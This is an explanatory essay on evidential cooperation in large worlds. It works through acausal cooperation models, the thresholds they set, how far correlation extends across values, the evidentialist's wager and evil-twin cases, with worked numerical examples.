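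Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, derives a rule of the same form for values instead of lives. A civilization can benefit its own values by x units or those of a randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit, and Christiano's dilemma corresponds to x = ½. Let f be the average overlap between your civilization's values and another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without acausal influence, you should help the random civilization if x is less than f. With it, the threshold rises to

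f + (1 − f) × (influence on civilizations that don't share your values ÷ influence on those that do)

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18%. He assumes a one-third chance of ending up with simple values, which a third of evolved civilizations would share, and a two-thirds chance of ending up with complex ones, in which case benefits to other civilizations would be worth 10% as much as benefits to one's own. He guesses that the influence ratio is a third, though he says he feels clueless about it. These guesses raise the threshold from 0.18 to about 0.45, so acausal influence makes helping strangers roughly two and a half times as valuable as it would otherwise be. Because 0.45 is slightly less than ½, you should still decline to cooperate in Christiano's dilemma on these numbers. Finnveden calls the numbers terrible, and they mainly show how close the decision can be when benefits are only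 twice the losses. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, which would push the threshold further below ½.

#### Selfish players

The rule is hardest to satisfy for selfish players, whom Christiano describes as people who mostly care about the future experiences of observers very similar to themselves. Those observers are also the most likely to make the same decisions, so C and K are high for the same few players and the covariance is large.

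Suppose a selfish player lives in a universe of a million players, 100 of whom are near-copies whose lives she values as much as her own. Her C is 0.9 with the copies and 0.01 with everyone else, so if she cooperates, about 10,089 more players do the same. Because the copies are very likely to follow her, she should expect 0.9 more deaths among them. The extra cooperation would save about 202 opponents, but they could be anyone, so the expected number of copies saved is only 0.02. By her own standards, the expected harm from cooperating is about 45 times the benefit. An impartial evaluator would want her to cooperate, since about 101 more people would survive overall.

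A little concern for strangers would change her decision. In this made-up universe, she should cooperate if she values a stranger's life at more than about 0.9% of a copy's. In a single game against a stranger with a C of 0.01, she would have to value the stranger's life at about half her own for cooperation to be the right choice. Christiano thinks most people have a mixture of selfish and impartial values, so the strength of their reason to cooperate depends on the mixture and on the numbers.

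In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden gives a related test for the values the argument needs. A person has what he calls universe-wide values if a large enough impact on distant regions would dominate her assessment of what to do. He leaves civilizations with purely local values out of his calculations because they have no reason to think about distant cooperation, so their decisions probably don't correlate with those of a civilization that does think about it.

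### When the other player predicts you

Christiano's remaining reason to cooperate, reciprocity, doesn't require the other player to resemble you. Suppose she is nothing like you but understands you well, and cooperates only with people who she predicts will cooperate with her. If you cooperate, that is evidence that she predicted it and is therefore cooperating too. Christiano likens this to ordinary trade. A seller is willing to hand over a toaster for a dollar because he expects to get the dollar if he has that policy and not otherwise. The players in the wormhole game can't talk or exchange anything, so each has to rely on predicting what the other will do.

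The one-game rule becomes R + C + K > 0.5 if R is the increase in the probability of her cooperating that comes through her forecast, and C now covers only the increase that comes from similarity. Christiano expects R to be small for civilizations like ours, which have no sophisticated prediction technology. One reader of the post objected that people predict their friends' choices quite well. Christiano replied that an opponent's forecast also depends on your past behaviour and on her experience with people like you, so a decision you are still unsure about can't shift it much.

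Weak predictions are more useful in a large universe. Suppose all your opponent can tell is that you overthink things. She can't distinguish you from the other overthinkers, a group Christiano labels S, but her beliefs about the group are right on average. If your choice makes a larger share of S cooperate, opponents expect more cooperation from everyone in S, and those who reciprocate will cooperate with its members more often. You get almost none of this reward yourself, because it goes to the whole group. An impartial player doesn't mind, since she cares about the rest of the group roughly as much as herself.

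The members of S gain 2% × E[C] × E[K], scaled down if opponents only sometimes reciprocate, and lose 1% × E[C × K]. These expressions are the same as before, except that the averages are now over S instead of all players. This can greatly reduce the covariance. If overthinking makes people both more likely to decide as you do and more likely to share your values, it contributes to the covariance across the whole universe but not within S, where everybody overthinks. Selfish players don't benefit much from this, because conditioning on what an opponent knows about them seldom removes the correlation between resembling them and being someone they care about.

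Reciprocity doesn't change the balance for someone who values all lives equally, because it increases deaths and lives saved in the same proportion. Suppose your cooperating goes with 11,000 more cooperators in S, and 5,500 of their opponents respond by cooperating. Of these 16,500 extra cooperators, 165 die, and the group saves 330 people. When influence works through similarity alone, the people who die are the ones who decide as you do, but here 55 of the 165 are opponents who cooperated because of what they predicted, and they may have little in common with you.

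Christiano considers the assumption about S the diciest step in his argument. If an opponent can't reason accurately about overthinkers, its beliefs won't depend on what they actually do. The relevant group would then have to be wider, and might even include logically impossible versions of overthinkers. He finds the assumption more plausible for updateless agents, because they set aside the facts that shape the opponent's beliefs. Opponents also need a reason to reciprocate. The best one he can think of is that each player expects the other to be more likely to cooperate in return, so both follow a policy like "cooperate if the other player uses a policy like this one". He expects this to start only between players who are impartial enough, find the argument convincing, and know enough about each other to check.

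Another reader doubted that reciprocity and correlation are distinct, since someone might have inherited a kind temperament because her ancestors kept meeting kind people, and in a sense that temperament is already a prediction about whoever she meets next. Christiano answered that he should have said "similarity" instead of "correlation". Two people can match because similar processes produced them, or because one has a model of the other and responds to it, and he thinks these work very differently. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* similarly distinguishes direct correlation from acausal trade, in which one party helps another on condition that the other does something in return.

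### Is this evidential cooperation in large worlds?

According to Christiano, "evidential cooperation in large worlds" usually refers to the combination of correlation and kindness. Some readers disagreed, and one pointed out that in Oesterheld's original proposal, agents promote each other's values, whatever those are, and need not care about each other's lives. Christiano replied that survival was only an example of something an agent might care about.

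Another reader gave the example of an agent that wants only paperclips. It has no kindness, yet it has a reason to cooperate, because distant agents might make paperclips in return. Christiano replied that this agent does care what happens to some other agents, the ones that make paperclips, and that the size of the universe is irrelevant to someone who cares only about what happens to her personally. The reader thought it would be less misleading to say that an agent has to care about what happens far away.

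This disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects how to read K. For the paperclip maximizer, a distant player's K is the number of paperclips that would exist because that player survived, and the calculation works as before. The conclusion that harm is half the benefit is harder to carry over, because it requires a common unit for harms and benefits. Lives provide one if everyone's life counts equally, but there is no obvious exchange rate between paperclips and lives, or between one civilization's art and another's relief from suffering.

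Christiano also mentions that C varies with the situation, but he doesn't model this. A copy of you playing against a rock has no reason to cooperate, and may decide quite differently from you. Cooperation makes the most sense with players whose values someone correlated with you might have had. He thinks accounting for this would, on the whole, strengthen the case for cooperating with other impartial players.

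He says the model has only a minor effect on his attitudes to some odd philosophical questions, that some of the correlations seem almost impossible to assess, and that there is a good chance the basic picture is completely wrong. These doubts are mostly about whether C is positive and how it varies between players. The arithmetic for an evaluator who counts lives equally is much safer because the size of C cancels out, but it still requires an average C above zero and a game in which cooperating does more good than harm.

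### What the sums leave out

In the wormhole game, everyone who dies from cooperating chose to take the risk, but the formulas don't depend on this. They also apply if each player is a ship's captain whose cooperation exposes one of her sailors to the 1% risk to save a sailor on another ship from the 2% risk. With an average C of 0.011, 110 more sailors die and 220 others survive, as before. But the 110 did not agree to the risk, and many people would think this a serious objection, even if the captain who made the original choice has no causal connection to them.

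The sums also leave out how the harms and benefits are distributed. If all million players have a C of 0.011, each of them runs an extra risk of 0.011% and escapes a risk of 0.022%, so everyone is better off in expectation. If instead 11,000 players have a C of 1 and the others have a C of 0, the totals don't change, but all 110 deaths are among the 11,000, and only about two or three of the 220 people saved can be expected to be. Someone who values lives equally is indifferent between the two cases, but someone who thinks that people who bear the harm should get a fair share of the benefit prefers the first.

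Even when cooperation makes everybody better off, there may be no obvious way to divide the gains. In an example from Oesterheld, three correlated players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and want to send each other pieces without communicating. You have one cake of each flavor and like vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second player has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavors equally. All three gain if you end up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second player gets the other strawberry cake, and the third gets the remaining two vanilla cakes. They also all gain if the third player takes 60% of all the cake and you and the second player are barely better off than before. Even if the players' decisions are closely correlated, they can't work out from the correlation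 which division to aim for or who deserves what.

Finally, cooperating in Christiano's game saves more lives than it takes. If cooperators still ran a 1% risk but saved their opponents from a risk of only 0.5%, 11,000 more cooperators would mean 110 deaths and 55 lives saved, and a stronger correlation would increase the net loss of life. An agent can also be wrong about which kind of game she is in, and the agents who reason like her will probably make the same mistake. If she values lives equally and thinks cooperating saves her opponent from a risk of either 2% or 0.5%, she should cooperate unless she thinks 0.5% is more than twice as likely as 2%.

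## Do choices correlate between agents with different values?

If you care about what happens everywhere, an exact copy of you has the same goals as you, so the two of you have nothing to trade. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can benefit your values only if your choice is evidence about what agents with different values will choose. But your choice is also evidence about agents who share your values. If you cooperate, they are more likely to cooperate too, and each one that does spends resources on other agents' goals that it would have spent on yours. Agents with different values may make up for this by spending some of their resources on your goals. If your choice isn't evidence about those agents, though, cooperating sets back your values and you get nothing in return.

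### A model with a million agents

Chi and Aldred (2024) give a numerical example in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. Of a million agents, ten thousand, including you, share your values, and the other 990,000 want things you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. An agent that defects produces $1 worth of whatever it values. An agent that cooperates produces $3 worth of value and divides it evenly among all million agents, so 3 cents goes toward your values, which 1% of agents hold.

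Your influence (the C of earlier sections) is 0.002 on each agent that shares your values and 0.001 on each of the others. You should therefore expect about 20 agents with your values and 990 with other values to go whichever way you go. Your values gain these amounts:

| Source | If you defect | If you cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| 20 agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
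| 990 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperating is worth about $9 more to you than defecting. Nearly all the benefit of cooperating comes from agents who don't share your values, while nearly all the benefit of defecting comes from agents who do. If you had no influence on agents with different values, cooperating would be worth only 63 cents to you, compared with $21 for defecting.

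As in the wormhole game, the split between the groups matters only to someone who favours her own values. An impartial person would count about 1,011 agents, including you, each producing $3 instead of $1.

### Why the ratio matters and the level doesn't

Let s be your influence on agents who share your values and d your influence on the others. Cooperating is better if

0.03 × (1 + 9,999s + 990,000d) > 1 + 9,999s

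which rearranges to

29,700d > 0.97 × (1 + 9,999s)

If s is 0.002, cooperation is the better choice only if d is more than about 0.00069, or 0.34 of s. Chi and Aldred assume d is half of s, so cooperation is the better choice in their example.

The 1 in the brackets is your own act. Once your influence adds up to many agents, you can ignore it, and the condition becomes that d must exceed about 0.33 of s, however large or small s is. Here is what happens if both influences change together, so that d is always half of s:

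| s | d | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $200.98 | $303.03 |

In the top row, your influence is so weak that the dollar you produce yourself is most of what is at stake, so you should defect. But with a billion agents instead of a million, in the same proportions, those tiny influences would give the same totals as the bottom row.

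More generally, suppose a share p of a very large population holds your values, and a cooperator produces B times as much as a defector. The break-even ratio is then

(1 − Bp) / (B × (1 − p))

This is Christiano's covariance condition for the case where you care fully about some agents and not at all about the rest. Setting B to 2 and p to 10% gives the 4/9 of the wormhole game. When few agents share your values, the ratio is close to 1/B. Being heavily outnumbered doesn't help you, because although more agents could benefit your values, each spends a smaller part of its $3 on them.

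Larger gains from cooperation therefore lower the ratio you need, but Chi and Aldred point out that large gains and strong influence may not go together. Misaligned superintelligent AI systems might be most able to benefit human values, but humans may have hardly any influence on their decisions. People probably have much more influence on their near-copies in other quantum branches. Those copies are less powerful, though, and would mostly be promoting the same values anyway.

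### Adding harm to the model

Defectors in this model don't damage anything. Suppose instead that each defector with different values destroys $0.01 worth of something you value, perhaps because paperclip factories pollute the places where wild animals live. If you defect, you should expect 990 more of these agents to defect, which destroys $9.90 worth of what you value. Defecting is now worth $11.10 instead of $21, while cooperating is still worth $30.33. The break-even ratio drops from 0.34 to about 0.26.

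This $9.90 is direct harm, which the comparison already includes. You could instead leave defecting at $21 and credit cooperation with the damage it prevents, which would make cooperating worth $40.23. The difference is $19.23 either way. Doing both would count the harm twice, and so would subtracting the harm, finding that defecting is still better, and then treating the same harm as a separate moral reason to cooperate.

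Counting the harm twice can change the decision. Suppose d is 0.23 of s. Cooperating is then worth $14.29, and defecting is worth $16.44 after subtracting about $4.55 of harm, so defecting is better. If you subtract the harm again, defecting seems worth only $11.89, and you cooperate by mistake. Someone who thinks harm is worse than a missed benefit of the same size can multiply the $4.55 by the weight she thinks is right, but she should still subtract the result only once.

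The harm, like the benefits of cooperation, depends on d. If your choice is no evidence about what agents with different values will do, your defecting doesn't make them any more likely to pollute. So you can't consistently refuse to cooperate because you think their choices never correlate with yours, and also worry that defecting will lead them to destroy what you care about. Your choice could still make agents who share your values more likely to act harmfully.

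All of this assumes that d isn't negative and that the other agents' goals are neutral from your point of view, rather than opposed to yours.

### Why correlation might cross values

If deciding whether to cooperate is mostly a matter of reasoning well, agents with different values could reach the same decision, just as two accountants with opposite politics will get the same total from the same column of figures.

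Chi and Aldred expect the ways agents reason to converge somewhat. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, successful agents should still resemble one another, because they reason in ways that work. Some of them will conclude that copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, generalize this, and arrive at something like ECL. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that this argument is contested.

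The second half of this argument is weaker. DiGiovanni argues that you can't choose a decision theory by asking which one performs best, because people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what performing well means. Avoiding options that are worse in every case is a sensible standard, for example, but it leaves a great deal undecided. ECL also has a more specific problem, which is that an agent that helps distant strangers never sees a reward for it. Whatever makes agents successful in their own neighbourhoods is therefore unlikely to favour this kind of reasoning.

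People with very different moral views sometimes agree about decision theory, which is a little evidence that choices can correlate between agents with different values. Finnveden gives the example of people who mainly want to create a very good future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, so different values don't rule out similar reasoning. However, many of these people have read the same papers and talked to one another, which isn't true of humans and aliens.

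#### Different options, same decision

Even agents who reason alike may face very different choices. An alien civilization deciding how to use a dense energy source doesn't have a button labelled "cooperate", and it may not be able to help the agents who could help it. Chi and Aldred answer this with a three-agent example:

| Agent | Gets by keeping | Can instead give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 | $4 to B |
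| B | $1 | $5 to C |
| C | $2 | $7 to A |

A can't help C, the only agent who can help her. But A and C can each think of their choice as one between keeping money and giving it. If they reason alike, A's giving is evidence that C gives. If everyone gives, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5, which is better for all three than if everyone keeps their money.

The payoffs determine how much influence each agent needs. A should give if doing so raises the probability that C gives by more than 1/7. B needs to raise the probability that A gives by more than 1/4, and C needs to raise the probability that B gives by more than 2/5. All three have the same abstract choice, but an agent with a lot to lose and little to gain needs a stronger correlation with its benefactor.

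Chi and Aldred suggest that the three agents might be copies of one language model, with prompts that differ only in which agent each copy is told it is. This makes the correlation easy to believe, but it avoids most of the difficulty, because the agents differ only in whose money they want. A paperclip maximizer and an art lover might have developed different ways of thinking as well as different goals, and we can't infer from the example how much of the correlation would remain.

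Chi and Aldred also propose a broader description, on which everyone faces a single decision about whether to commit to cooperating with other agents who take ECL seriously. The actions that follow from this commitment can differ completely from place to place. This broader description increases the number of agents who face the choice, but it also makes each particular act weaker evidence. Someone can sincerely adopt the policy and then, when helping would require a large sacrifice, find a reason why this case doesn't count. If distant agents do the same, she gains little from their commitments.

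### Why shared values might matter

In a post written in June 2023, Jim Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory but thinks it shouldn't noticeably change what humans work on. His main objection is that correlation between decisions is much more fragile than people assume. He warned that he had stated his views more strongly than he held them, and when he published the post later, he added that it might no longer reflect his views.

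He argues that two agents must accept compatible decision theories, and must also process information similarly enough, and have seen similar enough evidence, to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions correlate. People's beliefs can depend on their mood or on who told them something, so two versions of the same woman, told the same fact on different days by different people, might reach different conclusions.

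Buhler compares two possible opponents for Alice. One is Alice herself before lunch, and the other is a random agent somewhere in the universe who accepts acausal reasoning but has no shared origin with her. Alice's decision after lunch is surely more likely to match that of her earlier self. He concludes that decisions usually correlate because of a shared origin, such as genes or experiences, just as two animals that look alike are usually related. Genes and experiences also shape values, so the agents whose decisions correlate with Alice's are probably not a representative sample of everyone who accepts acausal reasoning, and are likely to share her values.

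This seems right about Alice's earlier self, but it doesn't determine the ratio, which is your average influence on agents who don't share your values divided by your average influence on agents who do. Near-copies might be only a small part of the group that shares your values. Suppose, in Chi and Aldred's model, that your influence is 0.9 on each near-copy and 0.001 on every other agent, whatever its values. If 10 of the 10,000 agents with your values are near-copies, your average influence on that group is about 0.0019, the ratio is 0.53, and you should cooperate. If 100 are near-copies, the average is about 0.01, the ratio is 0.1, and you should defect.

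It therefore matters how many different kinds of agents share your values. If you mainly want less suffering, you may share this goal with agents who arrived at it by many unrelated routes, most of them nothing like you. Buhler's argument is much more damaging to ECL if you want the universe to be full of a very particular human culture, because you may share your values with hardly anyone except your near-copies.

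He also objects that even if some of Alice's correlated agents have different values, she doesn't know which values those are. Only some routes lead an agent to decide as Alice does, and he sees no reason to think that agents with different values are equally likely to take them. She might try to predict the routes, but he thinks this would require impossibly detailed simulations and more effort than the possible gain would justify. She is more likely to end up helping agents who do nothing for her. Chi and Aldred are less worried because they think some actions, such as making future AI systems cooperative towards agents with other goals, would benefit a wide range of values.

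Buhler says DiGiovanni's essay supersedes his own post by making the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and he thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He suspects that agents' choices are much more strongly correlated when they share values, and he sketches a model of decision-making to support this. He later wrote that the essay basically held up, although he didn't consider the subject very important compared with others. He has also suggested that once an agent takes the right information into account, the only remaining correlations that should affect its decision may come from logical identities, such as two agents carrying out the same computation.

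If he is right about this, whether agents with different goals make correlated choices depends largely on which computation produces their decisions. Two such agents could both be working out whether the argument for ECL is sound, and they would get the same answer. But if each is working out whether cooperating serves its own goals, their inputs differ and they may get different answers.

For example, suppose we change the model so that 40% of agents want paperclips. Each cooperator then produces $1.20 of value for them, so a paperclip maximizer does better by cooperating than by producing $1 worth of paperclips, and would cooperate even if it followed causal decision theory. It reasons as well as you do, but your choice is no evidence about its choice, because it would cooperate anyway. You would get 3 cents from its cooperation whatever you did, so they give you no reason to cooperate.

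### How large is the ratio likely to be?

Finnveden has tried to estimate the ratio for humans with different values. He imagines someone who mainly wants to create a very good future and who helps people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He asks how much evidence this is that distant people in the second group will help the first, compared with the evidence that distant people in the first group will help the second.

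Your decision could be about equally strong evidence about agents who share your values and agents who don't, because the argument for ECL is nearly the same whichever group you start in. Finnveden counters that you already know something about how people in general respond to such arguments, mostly from watching them. Your own decision mainly adds information about agents who are unusually similar to you and in an unusually similar situation, and shared values may be part of that similarity. He accepts that your decision is the best evidence about people in exactly your position, but there are few of them, so a weaker influence on many more people counts for more.

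Averaging over his uncertainty, he thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He therefore thinks he should care at least 10% as much about those people's different values as about his own. He would be surprised if ECL gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of his own. He is even more doubtful about distant misaligned AI systems, whose minds and situations probably differ more from ours.

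With a ratio of exactly 10%, cooperating in Chi and Aldred's model is worth $6.57 and defecting is worth $21. Cooperating is then worthwhile only when others gain nine or ten times what you give up. Some opportunities are still that good, and anyone who previously gave no weight to other people's values should start taking them. The ratio of a third that Finnveden guessed for civilizations is almost exactly at the break-even point. Chi and Aldred don't take a joint position on the ratio, but Chi believes it is high enough for ECL to be worthwhile.

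Averaging the ratio can be misleading, because the level of influence matters again once you are unsure how far correlation extends. Suppose there are two possibilities. On the broad view, you have the same influence on everyone. On the narrow view, you influence only agents who share your values. The last column shows how likely the broad view has to be before you should cooperate in Chi and Aldred's model:

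| Influence on everyone, if broad | Influence on agents with your values, if narrow | Probability of the broad view needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 34% |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 83% |

People who think correlation extends across values usually think it's common, while those who think it stops at shared values usually think it's fragile. If so, the middle row is the most realistic, and someone who strongly suspects that Buhler and DiGiovanni are right might still have reason to cooperate. But if the narrow view is true and the universe contains very many near-copies of you, the bottom row may be closer to the truth. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers.

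### Is there a fact about how much two decisions correlate?

Some judgments about these correlations might be neither simply right nor simply wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben are deterministic computer programs that can read each other's code, but neither has time to run the other to the end. Ana notices that the two programs have a similar structure and concludes that Ben will probably match her choice. Ben looks at other features of the code and concludes that their choices are unrelated.

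Ben therefore defects. Ana cooperates, and finds out that Ben didn't match her this time. She can't find out what he would have done if she had defected. She is deterministic, so her program could not have defected on those inputs. Asking what Ben would have done if it had is more like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337 than asking what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. A physicist could in principle calculate the answer about the coin, but a contradiction implies everything, so no calculation gives the right answer about Ben.

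Ana and Ben could therefore agree about everything anyone can check and still disagree about how their decisions correlate. Any mistakes they make about this could also be self-sustaining. If both expected no correlation, both would defect, and neither would see any sign that they could have done better. An agent can partly avoid this problem by occasionally cooperating at random and seeing what happens, but that doesn't work with agents it will never observe.

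The problem may be smaller in practice, because agents that are good at predicting things they can check may all end up using similar methods, which would give similar estimates of correlations. It's hard to imagine a competent reasoner who thinks her exact copy will choose differently from her. Correlations are much harder to estimate between agents from different civilizations who want different things, and these are the correlations that determine the ratio. One careful person might estimate such a correlation at 0.2 and another at 0.5, and no later evidence will show that either is wrong.

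Such disagreements also weaken the correlation itself, because with the payoffs in Chi and Aldred's model, the first person defects and the second cooperates. Buhler thinks this could happen even between versions of himself. On a day when he felt ambitious, he would look for reasons to think another agent's decision correlated with his, then work out whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume it almost certainly didn't, decide the question wasn't worth his time, and defect.

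## What if some correlated agents want the opposite?

In Chi and Aldred's model, agents who don't share your values are indifferent to them, and damage what you value at most by accident. But a very large universe probably contains agents who want roughly the opposite of what you want. If they reason as you do, your working toward your goals is evidence that they are working against those goals. Doubting that acausal influence matters to rational choice may not avoid this problem, because there is an argument that you should often act on such influence even if you think it probably doesn't matter.

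### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose, box B holds ten or none, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Causal decision theorists think taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B, whatever the prediction was. Evidential decision theorists expect to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8.

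Suppose you are 99% confident in causal decision theory and 1% confident in evidential decision theory. If you weight the stakes on each theory by your confidence in it, taking both boxes wins by 0.99 lives to 0.088. If 1,025 other people face the same boxes, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to choose as you do, the evidential stakes rise to 99 lives, which is just enough to balance the two sides. With any more people, you should take one box. The causal stakes are still one life, because you don't cause anyone else's choice. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

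The wager depends on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory you think is probably false if the stakes under that theory are high enough. This is intuitive in some cases. If one box might hold a million doses and the other holds a stick of gum, most people would give up the gum, even if they usually favor causal decision theory. But you might also be unsure whether hedging is rational, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues assume this regress has a solution but don't offer one.

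### Evil twins

This calculation also applies when the correlated agents do harm. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds either $20,000 for the charity or nothing, depending on a 99% reliable prediction. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money. His decision matches yours perfectly, but he gives to an "anti-charity", where each dollar undoes the good done by one of yours.

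Without the twin, an evidential decision theorist would value taking one box at $9,600 more than taking both. The twin reduces this difference to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. If his boxes held twice as much as hers, she should take both boxes, because she would expect to lose less money for her charity than he would lose for his anti-charity.

The same thing can happen with large groups. Suppose you can do something that advances your goals by 10 units, and every other agent has a similar opportunity to advance its own. Your influence on each is 0.1, so for every ten agents, you should expect one more to act if you do:

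| | 1,000 share your goals, 900 have opposite goals | 900 share your goals, 1,000 have opposite goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Your own act | +10 | +10 |
| Extra acts by agents with your goals | +1,000 | +900 |
| Extra acts by evil twins | −900 | −1,000 |
| Total | +110 | −90 |

In the first case, the direct harm is 900 units, 90 times what you achieve yourself, but you should still act because the net acausal effect is +100. In the second case, the net acausal effect is −100, so you shouldn't act.

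The wager can therefore stop you from doing something whose visible effects are all good. In the second case, the act is worth 10 − 100q, where q is your confidence that acausal influence should count, so you should refrain if q is above 10%. With a hundred times as many agents of each kind, you should refrain if q is above 0.1%. MacAskill and colleagues accept this implication. They think that with enough evil twins, evidential decision theorists should take both boxes, and that the evidential stakes would still be larger than the causal ones. So the wager is a reason to base your choice on acausal effects, whether they favour acting or refraining.

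### Anti-correlated agents

Unlike an evil twin, an anti-correlated agent becomes less likely to make a choice when you make it, whatever its goals are. When you act for your own goals, the effect on them depends on both the other agent's goals and the direction of the correlation:

| | Agent shares your goals | Agent has opposite goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely to act if you do | Helps | Harms |
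| Less likely to act if you do | Harms | Helps |

Only positively correlated agents with opposite goals are evil twins. An anti-correlated agent with opposite goals is good for you, because it works against you less when you work harder.

We have better reasons to expect few anti-correlated agents than few evil twins. Oesterheld asks you to imagine that you think about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate slightly. If that agent were anti-correlated with the others, you should lower it, which seems absurd. A few eccentrics may reason as you do and then draw the opposite conclusion, but Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many.

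An agent might also try to become anti-correlated with others, hoping that its defection would make everyone else cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this plan fails. The agent would have to find out what the others do and then do the opposite, which means cooperating whenever they defect. It can't make them cooperate by defecting, just as you can't make the hundredth digit of π a 6 by committing to write down that digit and then writing a 6. And if its decisions already correlate positively with those of other agents, its attempt to exploit them is evidence that they are attempting the same thing.

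There is also a mathematical limit on anti-correlation, since most agents can't be anti-correlated with most others. For n agents who each either cooperate or defect, Oesterheld shows that the average covariance between two agents' choices can't be below

−1 / (4(n − 1))

but can be as high as 1/4. The lower limit exists because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, this means that an average agent's influences on all the others can't add up to less than −1. In a group of a million and one agents, an average agent's cooperating could therefore discourage at most one other agent in expectation, but could encourage up to a million.

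You could still be anti-correlated with most agents, since you might not be average. But MacAskill and colleagues think it is a standard inductive inference that most correlations are positive, unless you have a particular reason to think you are special.

No similar limit applies to evil twins, because all million and one agents could make the same choice while half of them wanted the opposite of what the other half wanted.

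### Does ignorance cancel the effect?

An obvious objection to the wager is that you don't know whether evil twins outnumber good twins (correlated agents who share your goals). Even if successful agents tend to reason in similar ways, good reasoning seems compatible with almost any goal. If you therefore give each column of the earlier table a 50% chance of being right, the expected acausal effect is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100, or zero. Only the 10 units from your own act remain, so acausal influence gives you no additional reason to act or refrain.

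MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if evil twins cancelled out the effect of all the other correlated agents. They are probably right about the actual numbers, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the effects could still cancel in expectation if we don't know which is larger. Similarly, if a coin has landed but you haven't looked at it, a bet on heads at even odds has an expected value of zero.

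A better reply is that your evidence is also unlikely to support a probability of exactly 50% that good twins are the larger group. In a comment on the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a reader argued that an expected acausal effect of almost exactly zero would be suspicious, because acausal influence multiplies even a little evidence across the universe. If your probability is 50.1%, the expected effect in the example is only +0.2 units. With a billion times as many agents, it is +200 million, and it would stay below the 10 units from your own act only if your probability were within about one part in 20 billion of 50%.

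Nobody can judge such things that precisely. This counts against exact cancellation, but it also makes it doubtful that such a tiny difference should decide what you do. That doubt is part of a wider problem of deep uncertainty about acausal effects. The wager would be stronger if there were a substantial reason to expect more good twins than evil ones, and there are at least three candidates.

#### You are one example

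You know of at least one agent who reasons as you do and has your goals, yourself, but you may not know of any evil twins. If you treat yourself as a random member of the two groups in the example, the chance that yours is the larger one rises from 50% to 1,000/1,900, or about 52.6%. The expected acausal effect is then about +5 units, half of what you achieve by yourself. If the possible splits were 1,800 to 100 and 100 to 1,800, the chance would be about 94.7% and the expected effect about +1,500.

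This reply is weaker than it looks, because every evil twin can reason in the same way about its own goals. Both groups would expect to benefit if everyone acted, even though each group can gain only at the other's expense. An updateless agent wouldn't make the inference, because it would choose its policy as if it didn't yet know that it existed. That returns the probability to 50% and the expected effect to zero.

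#### Goals and ways of deciding may go together

Buhler and DiGiovanni expect agents who share values to be more strongly correlated, which would make evil twins less of a threat. If your influence is 0.1 on each agent with your goals and 0.01 on each agent with opposite goals, then the 1,000 good twins add 1,000 to the value of acting and the 900 evil twins subtract 90. The net acausal effect would be negative only if evil twins outnumbered good twins by more than ten to one.

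This seems the strongest of the three replies because it doesn't require good twins to be more common. But it depends on how the opposed agents came to have their goals. Two activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate may have similar educations and argue in much the same way. They could be more closely correlated with each other than with most people on their own sides.

#### Evolution

Evolution probably favours some goals as well as some ways of reasoning. A species that sought out injuries and avoided food would soon die out, so few evolved creatures are likely to have such preferences. But on many other matters, such as whether a society should value tradition more than novelty, evolution could easily produce both views. We can also infer little from evolution about artificial minds, since their designers could give them almost any goals, by accident or on purpose. Evolution is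 therefore a better argument against anti-correlated agents than against evil twins, except where the disagreement is about something as basic as whether suffering is bad.

#### What if you could find out?

An evidential decision theorist might want to find out which group is larger before acting, but learning the answer could change which agents her decision is correlated with. Suppose she and all her twins, good and evil, investigate competently. She learns that her side is the majority, and her evil twins learn that theirs is the minority. The evil twins might wish that nobody would act, but their refraining is no longer evidence that the majority will refrain, because the majority now has different information and a good reason to act. Each agent's decision is then correlated only with the decisions of agents on its own side, so everyone acts.

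The evil twins do as much damage as before, but that damage no longer counts as direct harm from her choice, because they would do it whatever she decided. This is true only if the evil twins have also investigated and let the result affect their decisions. Her choice could still influence evil twins who never consider the question, or who get misleading evidence that they are the majority.

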